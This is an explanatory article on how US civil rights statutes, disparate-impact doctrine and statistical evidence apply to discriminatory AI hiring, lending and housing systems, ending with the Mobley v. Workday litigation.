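# Civil Rights Law as a Way to Act Against Harmful AI Systems

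## Civil rights law and the path from an AI harm to a remedy

Civil rights law in the United States is a group of federal and state statutes that forbid discrimination in particular activities, such as hiring, renting and lending. Congress passed most of the federal statutes between 1964 and 1990, long before employers and lenders began to use machine learning. Because the statutes govern decisions about people, they still apply when software makes or shapes the decision. A person harmed by an AI system can therefore sometimes sue under existing law. But the rules of proof were developed for human decision-makers, who have motives, and this makes them difficult to apply to software.

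Suppose a 52-year-old Black woman applies to an insurance company for an office job. The insurer runs applications through a scoring system that it leases from a software company, and she is rejected within the hour, before any person has read her résumé. To get a remedy, she has to show that the law covers the activity and protects one of her characteristics, that the rejection fits a legal theory of discrimination, and that she is suing the right party, and then she has to prove her case.

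### Settings, characteristics and statutes

Hiring is a covered setting, meaning an activity that a civil rights statute governs. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces, applies to employment agencies, unions, and employers with fifteen or more employees. It forbids them to refuse someone a job because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, according to the text in the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*. If similar software had kept the woman out of an apartment, she would turn to the Fair Housing Act of 1968, and for a loan to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Many harms happen outside any covered setting. Someone whom a chatbot insults during an idle conversation has not lost a job, a home or a loan, and these statutes usually provide no remedy.

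Race and sex are protected characteristics under Title VII, and a separate statute protects workers aged 40 and over, so the applicant has several possible claims. But civil rights law covers only the characteristics listed in its statutes, so a system that marks her down for a gap in her work history or a long commute does not break the law for that reason alone. In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) expect models to sort people into groups that no legislature has named, such as people who share a web browser or an apartment number, examples they take from other scholars. Such people have no claim unless the grouping also correlates with a protected characteristic.

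The main federal statutes all forbid disparate treatment, but they differ on disparate impact and on who may sue. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and a plaintiff must prove discriminatory intent or motive. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without justification, and it requires no proof of intent.

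| Statute | Covered setting | Protected characteristics | Impact claims | Who may enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title VII, Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Employment | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin | Yes, in the statute's text since 1991 | EEOC; Justice Department (public employers); injured person, after a charge to the EEOC |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) | Employment | Age, from 40 up | Yes, with an easier defense for employers; courts disagree about job applicants | EEOC; injured person, after a charge |
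| Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) | Employment, state and local government, businesses open to the public | Disability | Yes, for criteria that screen out disabled people | EEOC; Justice Department; injured person |
| Fair Housing Act | Sale, rental and financing of homes | Race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status, national origin | Yes, by Supreme Court ruling (2015) | Housing department (HUD); Justice Department; injured person |
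| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) | Credit | Race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, public assistance income | Disputed | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and other regulators; Justice Department; injured person |
| Title II, Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Hotels, restaurants, theaters and similar places | Race, color, religion, national origin | Disputed | Justice Department; injured person, for an injunction |
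| Title VI, Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Programs with federal funding | Race, color, national origin | Only under agency regulations | Funding agencies; Justice Department; injured person, for intentional discrimination only |
| Section 1981 (from the Civil Rights Act of 1866) | Making and enforcing contracts, including jobs | Race | No | Injured person |
| Section 1557, Affordable Care Act | Health programs with federal funding | Race, color, national origin, sex, age, disability | Disputed | Health department; injured person |

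For credit, the federal regulation under ECOA had contained an "effects test" since 1977, as the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) recounts, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau deleted it effective July 21, 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig cautioned in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may not agree with the Bureau's reading of the statute. Disparate-impact claims have stronger legal support in housing. HUD (2026) proposed in January to delete its own regulation on disparate impact, but it cannot repeal the Supreme Court ruling that recognizes these claims.

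Disabled applicants have one more route, which is not in the table. The ADA requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, so an applicant who cannot use a timed online assessment can ask for another format. If the employer refuses without justification, the applicant does not need statistics about other applicants to sue.

### Why software strains the intent test

Disparate treatment is easy to recognize when a person gives software a discriminatory instruction. An employer that sets a filter to reject women discriminates intentionally, whether a clerk or a computer applies it. Under Title VII, the plaintiff in such a case has to show only that sex was a motivating factor in the decision, and the employer cannot use business necessity as a defense.

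With most AI systems, nobody gives that instruction. A model learns from past records which features of earlier applicants were correlated with the outcome it has to predict, and it has no motive in any sense a court could use. The plaintiff must therefore look for a motive among the many people around it. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, lists as candidates the people whose past decisions make up the training data, the engineers who chose that data and tested the system, and the users who put it to work. The chapter discusses the Constitution's equal protection clause, which in practice bars only intentional discrimination, but a plaintiff with a treatment claim under a statute must search for a motive in much the same way. Complex models make the search harder because their workings are often difficult to explain in a way that would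 let a judge infer a human purpose.

Knowing about a bias is not enough to establish discriminatory intent. The chapter describes how Amazon discovered in 2015 that a résumé-screening tool it had built, but not used, was penalizing women's applications. The chapter argues that even if Amazon had deployed the tool and an employee had noticed the pattern, this knowledge would not have made the bias intentional discrimination under the Constitution.

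Removing the protected characteristic from the data does not solve the problem either. Banks and colleagues describe a lender whose model predicts which borrowers will default without using race as an input. But applicants who shop at certain stores, keep accounts at certain banks or live in certain census tracts default more often, and the model uses those patterns. These variables predict default partly because of what they reveal about race, since residential segregation, gaps in inherited wealth and unequal access to mainstream credit have affected where people live, shop and bank. The model therefore produces racial disparities even though it works as its designers intended.

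Each of those variables is a proxy, meaning that it stands in for a protected characteristic because the two are correlated. Whether using a proxy counts as disparate treatment depends largely on how it entered the decision. A loan officer who picks out census tracts to avoid Black borrowers commits disparate treatment. When a model uses the same tracts because they predict default, no one has chosen to use race, and Banks and colleagues think the Supreme Court would not regard the result as a racial classification. They cite *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), where the leading opinion treated a criterion for removing jurors as race neutral although it might well exclude Latinos disproportionately. Deleting the proxies is not very promising, since almost everything in a large consumer dataset is correlated with race to some degree.

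The federal government has nevertheless challenged an algorithm as intentional discrimination. In June 2022 it sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, over a system that disproportionately delivered housing ads for majority-Black zip codes to Black users and ads for majority-white zip codes to white users. The complaint alleged that Meta intentionally discriminated through the design and use of its algorithms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Rights* records that the government filed the complaint together with a proposed settlement, which the court entered within days, so no judge decided whether the theory was sound.

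### Disparate impact and its three steps

Most claims about AI systems depend on disparate impact because plaintiffs will usually be unable to prove intent. The theory comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), a suit by thirteen Black workers at a power plant in North Carolina. Until 1965 the company had confined Black employees to its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job elsewhere in the plant. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests, in addition to having a high school diploma, to work in any other department. The requirements were the same for everyone, but 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the same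 two.

The court of appeals found no intention to discriminate and let the requirements stand. The Supreme Court reversed. It read Title VII to forbid practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless business necessity justifies them, and it put the burden of showing that necessity on the employer. Duke Power could not meet that burden because it had adopted the requirements without studying whether they predicted performance, and employees without a diploma or a test score were doing the jobs well. The company's good intentions, which included paying two-thirds of the tuition for workers who went back to high school, made no difference.

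The Court weakened the theory in 1989, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*. Congress answered with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII. The text divides the burden of proof into steps, which in the insurance case would run as follows:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice, here the insurer's use of the score, causes a disparate impact on the basis of race or sex.
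2. The insurer shows that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the insurer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice or model that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity, which the insurer refuses to adopt.

A plaintiff normally has to tie the disparity to each practice she challenges. But if she can demonstrate that the elements of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis," the text allows the court to treat the whole process as one practice. This exception could matter for automated hiring, for example when a résumé parser, a personality test and a ranking model all feed into one score for an applicant.

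Her age claim would be harder to win. Under the ADEA, an employer can defeat a disparate impact claim by pointing to a reasonable factor other than age, which is much easier than proving business necessity.

Housing law also came to allow impact claims, but later and without an amendment like the one of 1991. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), a nonprofit objected to how Texas awarded tax credits for low-income housing. The state had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units in areas where less than 10% of residents were white, compared with 37.4% in areas that were at least 90% white, and the nonprofit argued that this kept Dallas segregated. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows impact claims. The majority relied on the Act's ban on making a home "otherwise"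 unavailable because of race, a phrase about results rather than motives. It also noted that all nine federal appeals courts to consider the question had accepted such claims by 1988, when Congress amended the Act and left the wording in place. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented on the ground, as the Federalist Society summarizes it, that *Griggs* had misread Title VII.

The steps in housing cases resemble those in employment. The defendant has to show that the practice is necessary to achieve a valid interest, and under the HUD regulation the Court described, the plaintiff then has to prove that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest. The majority also narrowed the theory. It said that a plaintiff who shows a statistical disparity must also identify a policy that causes it, and that judges should dismiss weak claims early. The Court called the causation requirement "robust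 causality" and hoped it would keep defendants from adopting racial quotas to avoid lawsuits. Morris-Sammons (2025), in *Pleading for Housing Justice*, argues that the requirement has since become a serious obstacle for communities of color because courts apply it without regard to the history of segregation.

Plaintiffs may find that requirement easier to meet when software makes the decision than when a person does. The Court doubted that a developer's one-time choice of a building site was a policy. But a landlord who runs every application through the same model plainly has a policy, and an expert can measure the disparity from the model's recorded scores if the plaintiff can obtain them.

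Companies that use AI systems are likely to have a stronger defense at the second step. Duke Power lost because it had never checked whether its tests predicted anything. A company that sells a scoring model has usually built it to predict something and can produce figures for its accuracy. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* reports that scholars worry employers will therefore satisfy business necessity almost automatically, even when the model works through proxies. Banks and colleagues argue that in the 1960s, removing an arbitrary barrier often made hiring both fairer and more accurate, whereas a model that picks up real inequalities can become more accurate as its disparities grow.

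That difficulty is real but probably smaller than it looks. *Griggs* requires a test to measure fitness for the job, and many hiring models predict something else, such as which applicants past managers liked. A plaintiff may also still win at the third step by showing that a less discriminatory alternative was available. Banks and colleagues themselves cite research on public policy models in which greater fairness reduced accuracy only negligibly, and an employer that knows its tool is biased will struggle to explain why it did not adjust it. In *When Machines Discriminate*, a report for a civil rights coalition, Bains adds that disparate impact theory gives companies a reason to test for disparities before anyone sues.

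### Defendants, plaintiffs and remedies

The insurer in the example is the deployer, the organization that uses an AI system on people. The software company is the developer, which builds the system or supplies it to others. Suing the deployer is simpler, because Title VII applies to employers and the insurer made the hiring decision. The developer may be the more useful defendant, since one model can score applicants for hundreds of employers. Title VII does not mention software suppliers, but it does cover an employer's "agent," and at least one federal court has accepted that a supplier of hiring software can be liable as an agent.

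Before suing under Title VII, the applicant must file a charge with the EEOC within 180 days of the rejection, or generally within 300 days if she has first gone to a state or local agency with power over the matter. If the EEOC dismisses the charge, or 180 days pass without a lawsuit or a settlement, it notifies her and she has 90 days to sue. These deadlines are short for someone who may not know that software rejected her. Still, her private right of action, the right to sue without leaving the case to an agency, matters more since federal agencies stopped pursuing impact claims. In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department argued that the usual form of impact liability under Title VII is unconstitutional, but the opinion did not end private suits, as Zheliabovskii (2026) pointed out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*.

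People who deal with schools, public agencies and other recipients of federal money are worse off. Title VI covers those programs, but the U.S. Supreme Court sharply limited its use in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). Alabama's public safety department, which took federal funds, gave its driver's license exam only in English. Martha Sandoval sued on behalf of people who could not take it, relying on a Justice Department regulation that barred recipients from using methods with a discriminatory effect. Two lower courts ruled in her favor.

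The Supreme Court reversed, again by five votes to four, without deciding whether the policy was discriminatory. The majority reasoned that private persons may sue to enforce Title VI itself, but that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination, and the regulation forbade conduct that the statute permits. Only Congress can create a right to sue, the majority held, and it did not create one in the section of Title VI that lets agencies write regulations. That section lets agencies enforce their rules themselves, for instance by cutting off funds after a warning and a report to Congress. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the dissenters, replied that the Court's earlier cases had already recognized suits like this one.

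If a state university's admissions software rejects Black applicants at a much higher rate and nobody intended it, those applicants cannot themselves sue under Title VI for disparate impact. They depend on the agency that funds the university to act, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact provisions of its own Title VI regulations.

A successful plaintiff's remedy also depends on the legal theory. Under Title VII, a court can order the employer to stop a practice, hire the applicant, pay her legal fees, and pay lost wages going back at most two years before she filed her charge. The 1991 Act added compensatory and punitive damages, but, as the EEOC notes, only for intentional discrimination. The job applicant at the insurer who wins on disparate impact may therefore get little money but obtain a court order that changes how the insurer hires everyone else.

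The law limits what that order can require. Under *Inclusive Communities*, judges in housing cases should concentrate on removing the offending practice and look for race-neutral ways to do so. In employment, Title VII forbids adjusting scores on job-related tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. If a model's output counts as such a test, the insurer could drop the model, retrain it on better data or change what it predicts, but it could not add points to the scores of Black applicants.

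## Proving that an algorithm has an unlawful disparate impact

The woman the insurance company rejected knows only her own result. To bring an impact claim, she has to show how the score affected Black applicants, or women, as a group. Her expert witness will usually compare selection rates, the share of each group's applicants the insurer accepted. A large enough disparity gives her a prima facie case, which is enough evidence to make the insurer justify the score but does not yet prove discrimination.

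### Measuring the disparity

The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate (p₁) divided by that of the most selected group (p₂):

adverse impact ratio = p₁ / p₂

If the score lets through 300 of 1,000 Black applicants and 450 of 1,000 white applicants, the rates are 30% and 45%, and the ratio is 0.67. The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, so experts also test whether chance could have produced the gap. A common choice is the two-proportion z-test. It divides the gap by the typical variation one would expect if both groups had the same chance of selection:

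z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. In the example, p is 0.375, the square root is about 0.0217, and z is 0.15 divided by 0.0217, or about 6.9. By convention, a result is statistically significant at the 5% level when z exceeds 1.96, because chance alone produces a gap that large only about once in twenty samples.

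| Selected from each group | Adverse impact ratio | z | How often chance alone gives a gap this large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 of 1,000 and 450 of 1,000 | 0.67 | 6.9 | Less than once in a billion |
| 6 of 20 and 9 of 20 | 0.67 | 1.0 | About one time in three |
| 44,000 of 100,000 and 45,000 of 100,000 | 0.98 | 4.5 | About once in 150,000 |

The employer with 40 applicants has the same ratio as the one with 2,000, but its figures are weak evidence because the sample is so small. For samples this small, experts often prefer Fisher's exact test, which computes the probabilities directly. With 200,000 applicants, a gap of one percentage point is almost certainly not due to chance, but it may be too small to matter.

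Developers often rely on a simpler test, the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of disparate impact. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) traces the rule to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC is now moving to rescind the guidelines. Under the guidelines (EEOC, 2024), agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact and generally do not treat a higher ratio that way, but there are exceptions. A smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small or if a recruiting drive has made the applicant pool unusual.

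The four-fifths rule is not the legal test for disparate impact. The agencies meant it to guide their own enforcement, and the Supreme Court described it in 1988 as no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) repeated the point for hiring software. In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) warn that machine learning researchers overemphasize the rule, but they wrongly write that the Supreme Court endorsed it in *Griggs*, which was decided seven years before the agencies' guidelines were issued.

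Used alone, the rule often flags employers who have done nothing wrong. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) reports simulations in which ratios often fell below four-fifths even though the groups did not differ. If all 40 applicants in the table, 20 in each group, had the same 37.5% chance of selection, one group's selection rate would still fall below four-fifths of the other's by chance about 57% of the time.

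The four-fifths rule also misses real disparities, especially when most people are selected. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails the rule with a ratio of 0.75, while the second passes with 0.81, even though the gap between its hiring rates is 17 percentage points, compared with 0.5 at the first.

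A court may find a disparate impact even when the gap between groups is very small. The Boston police tested the hair of officers and applicants for drugs. According to Quimbee's *Jones v. City of Boston*, over 99% of white people and over 98% of Black people tested negative, a ratio of about 0.99. In 2014 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the plaintiffs had nevertheless shown a disparate impact. Courthouse News recounts the court's example of a department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers, which could dismiss 90 Black officers and no white ones without breaking the four-fifths rule, since 82% of the Black officers would remain.

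The court also declined to require practical significance, meaning a gap large enough to matter. According to Maatman and Riley (2014), it reasoned in part that showing a small disparity to be statistically significant generally takes a large sample, which would keep many such cases out of court. That safeguard is weaker for software that screens hundreds of thousands of people, because those samples are large. Other courts do consider the size of the gap, so a plaintiff with figures of 44% and 45% might get past the first step in Boston and fail elsewhere.

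Many models produce a score and leave the employer to choose the cutoff, so the size of the disparity can depend on that choice. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves of the same width, with one group's average half a standard deviation lower. If the employer sets a low cutoff that 84% of the higher-scoring group passes, the ratio of the lower-scoring group's pass rate to the higher-scoring group's is 0.82. The ratio falls to 0.62 if half of the higher-scoring group passes, and to 0.42 if only 16% do. An expert therefore has to test the cutoff the employer used or, if recruiters worked down a ranked list, find out whom they contacted.

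### Inferring race when nobody recorded it

These calculations require knowing each applicant's race. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers should keep records of selection by race and sex, and agencies may infer an adverse impact if an employer has no such data and has too few members of the group in the job. But applicants may decline to answer, and federal rules generally forbid lenders from asking about race except for mortgages. Chien and colleagues, who examined 15 enforcement actions over algorithms, list missing group data among five problems that researchers could help solve.

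Analysts usually fill the gap with a statistical estimate. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames and neighborhoods:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and Black Americans are three times as likely as white Americans to live in her neighborhood. The method then gives her a 75% probability of being Black. The analyst can assign her to the more likely group, or include her in both groups, with a weight of 0.75 in the Black group and 0.25 in the white group. The estimates tend to be less reliable for Black and white Americans, who share many surnames, than for Hispanic and Asian Americans.

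Errors in these labels usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose the true selection rates are again 30% and 45%, but a quarter of the people in each inferred group belong to the other. If the errors are unrelated to who was selected, the measured rates become 33.75% and 41.25%. The ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.82, so an employer that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it. With 1,000 people in each inferred group, the gap remains statistically significant, but z drops from 6.9 to about 3.5.

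Sometimes errors in inferring race exaggerate the disparity. If a model marks down certain zip codes and the analyst infers race partly from zip codes, the analyst will count the applicants whom the model treated worst as Black, and will count Black applicants from mostly white areas, who scored better, as white. The ordinary z-test ignores this uncertainty. A careful expert would ask a sample of applicants for their race, compare the answers with the estimates, and report a range for the disparity.

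### Finding the practice in a chain of models

The plaintiff must also identify the practice behind the disparity, and the insurer's software may contain several: a parser that extracts skills from résumés, a model that scores them, and another that ranks the remaining applicants for a recruiter. The expert can calculate the ratio of selection rates at each stage, counting only the applicants who reached it. Multiplying these ratios gives the ratio for the whole process, so three stages with ratios of 0.9 would each pass the four-fifths rule but together produce a ratio of 0.73, which fails it.

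A gap that appears at one stage may be caused by an earlier stage. If the parser fails to recognize degrees from historically Black colleges, the scoring model will receive incomplete résumés and give them low scores, and the scoring model will appear to be the cause. Chien and colleagues call this problem cascading bias and count it among the gaps in current research. If the plaintiff can get access to the system, an expert can look for the cause by rerunning recorded applications with one component corrected or removed and seeing how the gap changes. Raghavan and Kim consider comparisons of selection rates a poor fit for software that only extracts or writes text about applicants, since that software doesn't select anyone.

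If the expert cannot separate the components, the statute's exception for inseparable processes may help the plaintiff. How generously judges should treat plaintiffs here is contested. In its June 2026 opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argues that from the outset, before seeing any internal records, a plaintiff must identify the practice and plausibly allege that it caused the disparity. The office also objects that, under the 1978 guidelines, the employer is expected to look for the responsible component once the whole process shows an adverse impact.

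Under the same guidelines, agencies usually take no action over one component of a selection process if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. Employers cannot rely on that policy in court. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court let Black employees who had failed a promotion exam challenge it, even though the employer's final promotions had not disfavored Black candidates. An employer therefore cannot defend a biased screening model by showing that its final selections were balanced.

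### Showing business necessity

Employers have traditionally shown business necessity through validation, a study of whether a selection procedure measures what the job requires. The guidelines accept three kinds of study. A criterion-related study compares scores with job performance, for instance by checking whether high scorers later process claims more accurately. A content study shows that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures a trait, such as conscientiousness, that matters for success in the job.

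A developer's accuracy figures most resemble criterion-related evidence. They help the insurer if the model predicts something like errors in processing claims, but not if it only reproduces past recruiters' decisions. The insurer also knows how its employees performed but not how the people it rejected would have performed, so a model can look accurate among employees and still be inaccurate for the kinds of people the insurer rarely hired.

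The study must also support the way the employer uses the score. Under the guidelines, evidence that justifies a pass mark may not be enough to justify ranking applicants by the same test. A model might identify people who cannot do the work but be unable to tell a good applicant from a slightly better one. In that case, ranking adds to the disparity for little benefit.

The Office of Legal Counsel argues for a far easier defense. On its reading, an employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to pursue a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests are presumed to be job related. It objects that the guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study alone. That objection has some force for small employers, but it does not justify excusing a developer with large datasets from checking whether its model predicts good work. The opinion is hard to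 reconcile with *Griggs* on this point, and judges in private suits are free to reject it.

### Why fairness measures conflict

A valid model can still produce a large disparity. Suppose 50% of one group's applicants and 30% of another's would succeed at a job. A perfect predictor selects exactly those people, so the adverse impact ratio is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. The table compares this predictor with two others, for 1,000 applicants in each group. It lists figures for the group with the higher success rate first.

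| Model | Number selected | Adverse impact ratio | Selected people who would succeed | Capable people selected | Unsuitable people selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect predictor | 500 and 300 | 0.6 | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% |
| Imperfect predictor | 500 and 300 | 0.6 | 80% and 80% | 80% and 80% | 20% and 9% |
| Equal selection rates | 500 and 500 | 1.0 | 100% and 60% | 100% and 100% | 0% and 29% |

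Each of these columns has a claim to measure fairness. The imperfect predictor is equally reliable for both groups and finds capable people equally often, yet an unsuitable applicant from the first group is more than twice as likely to get through. Equal selection rates remove the disparity in hiring, but now 200 people from the second group get jobs in which they will fail. The conflict follows from a simple identity:

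selection rate = success rate × share of capable people selected / share of selected people who would succeed

If both shares on the right are the same for two groups, their selection rates must differ exactly as their success rates do, no matter how well the algorithm is engineered.

Disparate impact law considers selection rates at the first step and accuracy when the employer defends itself. The perfect predictor's selection rates would establish a prima facie case against the employer using it, but its accuracy would very likely provide a complete defense. Starting with selection rates is also practical because they can be calculated for every applicant, whereas error rates require knowing how rejected applicants would have performed.

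The example takes the success rates of 50% and 30% as given. In a real dataset, success often means a supervisor's rating or how long someone stayed in the job. If supervisors underrate Black employees, a model that predicts those ratings perfectly will reproduce the bias. A plaintiff can therefore challenge the measure of success as well as the model.

Real models are also far from perfect, which often leaves room to reduce a disparity with little loss of accuracy. Raghavan and Kim note recent evidence that the loss may be mild, and Banks and colleagues cite public policy research that found negligible losses. There is also a mathematical reason to expect small losses at first. A plot of the lowest achievable error against the size of the disparity is normally flat around its lowest point, so the first reductions in disparity lower accuracy very little. Eliminating the disparity completely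 can still lower accuracy substantially.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Models with the same accuracy can make their mistakes on different people. Suppose 500 Black and 500 white applicants apply, and half of each group would do the job well. One model wrongly rejects 50 capable Black applicants and wrongly accepts 50 unsuitable white ones, so it selects 200 Black and 300 white applicants, a selection-rate ratio of 0.67. Another wrongly rejects 25 and wrongly accepts 25 in each group, so it selects 250 from each. Both models make 100 mistakes and are 90% accurate, but only the first selects Black applicants at a lower rate than white applicants.

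Differences like this can arise from small choices, such as which variables the developer includes or which random numbers start the training. Developers can also deliberately look for better versions. Raghavan and Kim describe a common routine in which a company tests a model for disparities, removes the data that contribute to them, rebuilds the model and repeats the process until the model passes. Other methods add a penalty for disparity during training and don't use race as an input to the finished model. Whether an employer may lawfully choose a model because it has a smaller racial disparity is disputed.

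The alternative that a plaintiff must present in court need not be a new model. In the Boston case, the First Circuit found in 2016 that the hair test was job related and consistent with business necessity. But NT Lakis' *Hair Testing Ruling by First Circuit Illustrates Challenge of Defending Selection Practice* reports that the court left a jury to decide whether the department should have followed up with random urine tests to catch false positives. An applicant could likewise propose a different cutoff, human review of borderline scores, or a competitor's product with a smaller disparity.

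Few plaintiffs have won by proposing a less discriminatory alternative, according to Raghavan and Kim. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers are supposed to investigate suitable alternatives as part of any validity study. The Office of Legal Counsel would make the plaintiff's task harder. It argues that she must prove her alternative is equally effective, taking cost and other burdens into account, and that she must lose if its equal effectiveness is reasonably debatable. A small loss of accuracy could then defeat her claim, even though the guidelines might tolerate that loss in a procedure that is "substantially" as valid.

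For a large AI system, producing an alternative may mean training a comparable model, which few plaintiffs can afford. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show that a better model exists without building it. On a graph of prediction error against the gap between two groups' selection rates, the best achievable combinations form a curve called the Pareto frontier. Along this curve, reducing the gap increases the error. If the defendant's model lies well away from the frontier, another model could have the same error and a smaller gap.

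Tracing the frontier for a large model would ordinarily require training many large models. Cen and colleagues derived an approximate formula for it, a scaling law, which in simplified form is:

lowest error = a + b/N^α + b/D^β + h(gap)

N is the size of the model, D is the number of training examples, and a, b, α and β are constants. The function h describes how the error changes with the gap and does not depend on N or D. A larger model or dataset therefore lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. A plaintiff could train small models with different penalties for disparity, fit the constants to their results, and insert the size of the defendant's model to estimate its frontier. She would need small samples of the training and test data and estimates of N and D, but not the defendant's model itself. The full formula has seven unknown constants, so the authors calculate that as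 few as seven small models could be enough.

The evidence so far is encouraging but thin. Cen and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 artificial data points, with three training runs at each of 100 penalty settings, far more than the minimum of seven. The curves shifted with model size much as the formula predicted, even though the data broke one of its assumptions. But the artificial outcomes otherwise followed the pattern the formula assumes, and the tests did not vary the amount of data or use real applicants. More than one set of constants fitted the same results, so the estimated frontier depends partly on the analyst's choices, which a defendant's expert would quickly attack.

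Under Title VII, it also matters whether the employer refuses to adopt an alternative, and it is hard for an employer to refuse a model that has been plotted on a graph but not built. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict how courts will receive this evidence. They suggest that if a judge finds it insufficient, a plaintiff could still use it to support a request for the model and data that the defendant has withheld.

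## When the company that built the system can be sued

Title VII plainly covers the insurance company, but it is less clear whether it covers the software company that scored the applicant. Federal employment statutes regulate employers, employment agencies and unions, and credit law regulates creditors. The Fair Housing Act mostly lists forbidden acts without specifying who can commit them. If courts read these laws narrowly, applicants would have to sue each employer separately over the same model.

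The leading test case is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California against a large supplier of HR software. The rulings so far decide which claims may go forward, and at that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates.

### The allegations against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized his allegations in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Mobley alleged that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's platform, and that all of them rejected him. His résumé listed his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black college, so software could have inferred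 his age and race. Some employers also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and he alleged that people with depression are likely to do worse on these tests.

One night he applied for a job at the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job that, he alleged, required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there.

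A rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that software sent it, but doesn't show why. The employer could have told the system to reject anyone who lacked a particular certificate. The number of rejections is also hard to interpret. According to a Workday witness, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. The plaintiffs cite this testimony, which Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) relays from Reuters. If each application independently had that chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. Mobley's record is unusual, but so many people use the platform that some will have a similar record by chance.

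### From "employment agency" to "agent"

Mobley first argued that Workday was an employment agency, and the court dismissed that complaint in January 2024. A month later, he also argued that Workday was an agent of the employers or an "indirect employer" (Law and the Workplace, 2024). The EEOC supported him in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024).

On July 12, 2024, Judge Lin rejected the employment agency theory for good because the statutes define an agency as someone who regularly procures workers for employers. She read "procures" to mean "finds". Mobley had found the openings himself, and Workday only screened him afterwards. A developer whose software searches for candidates and brings them to recruiters would fit the definition better.

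The agent theory succeeded. Title VII, the ADA and the ADEA all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that this wording makes employers liable for their agents' actions but does not make the agents liable. It relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that employees cannot sue individual supervisors under Title VII. Lin found that Workday had raised the argument too late and that the argument was wrong in any case. She reasoned that *Miller* protected individuals who had limited resources and whom the employer could discipline, while Workday is a company that, according to Mobley, its customers do not closely control.

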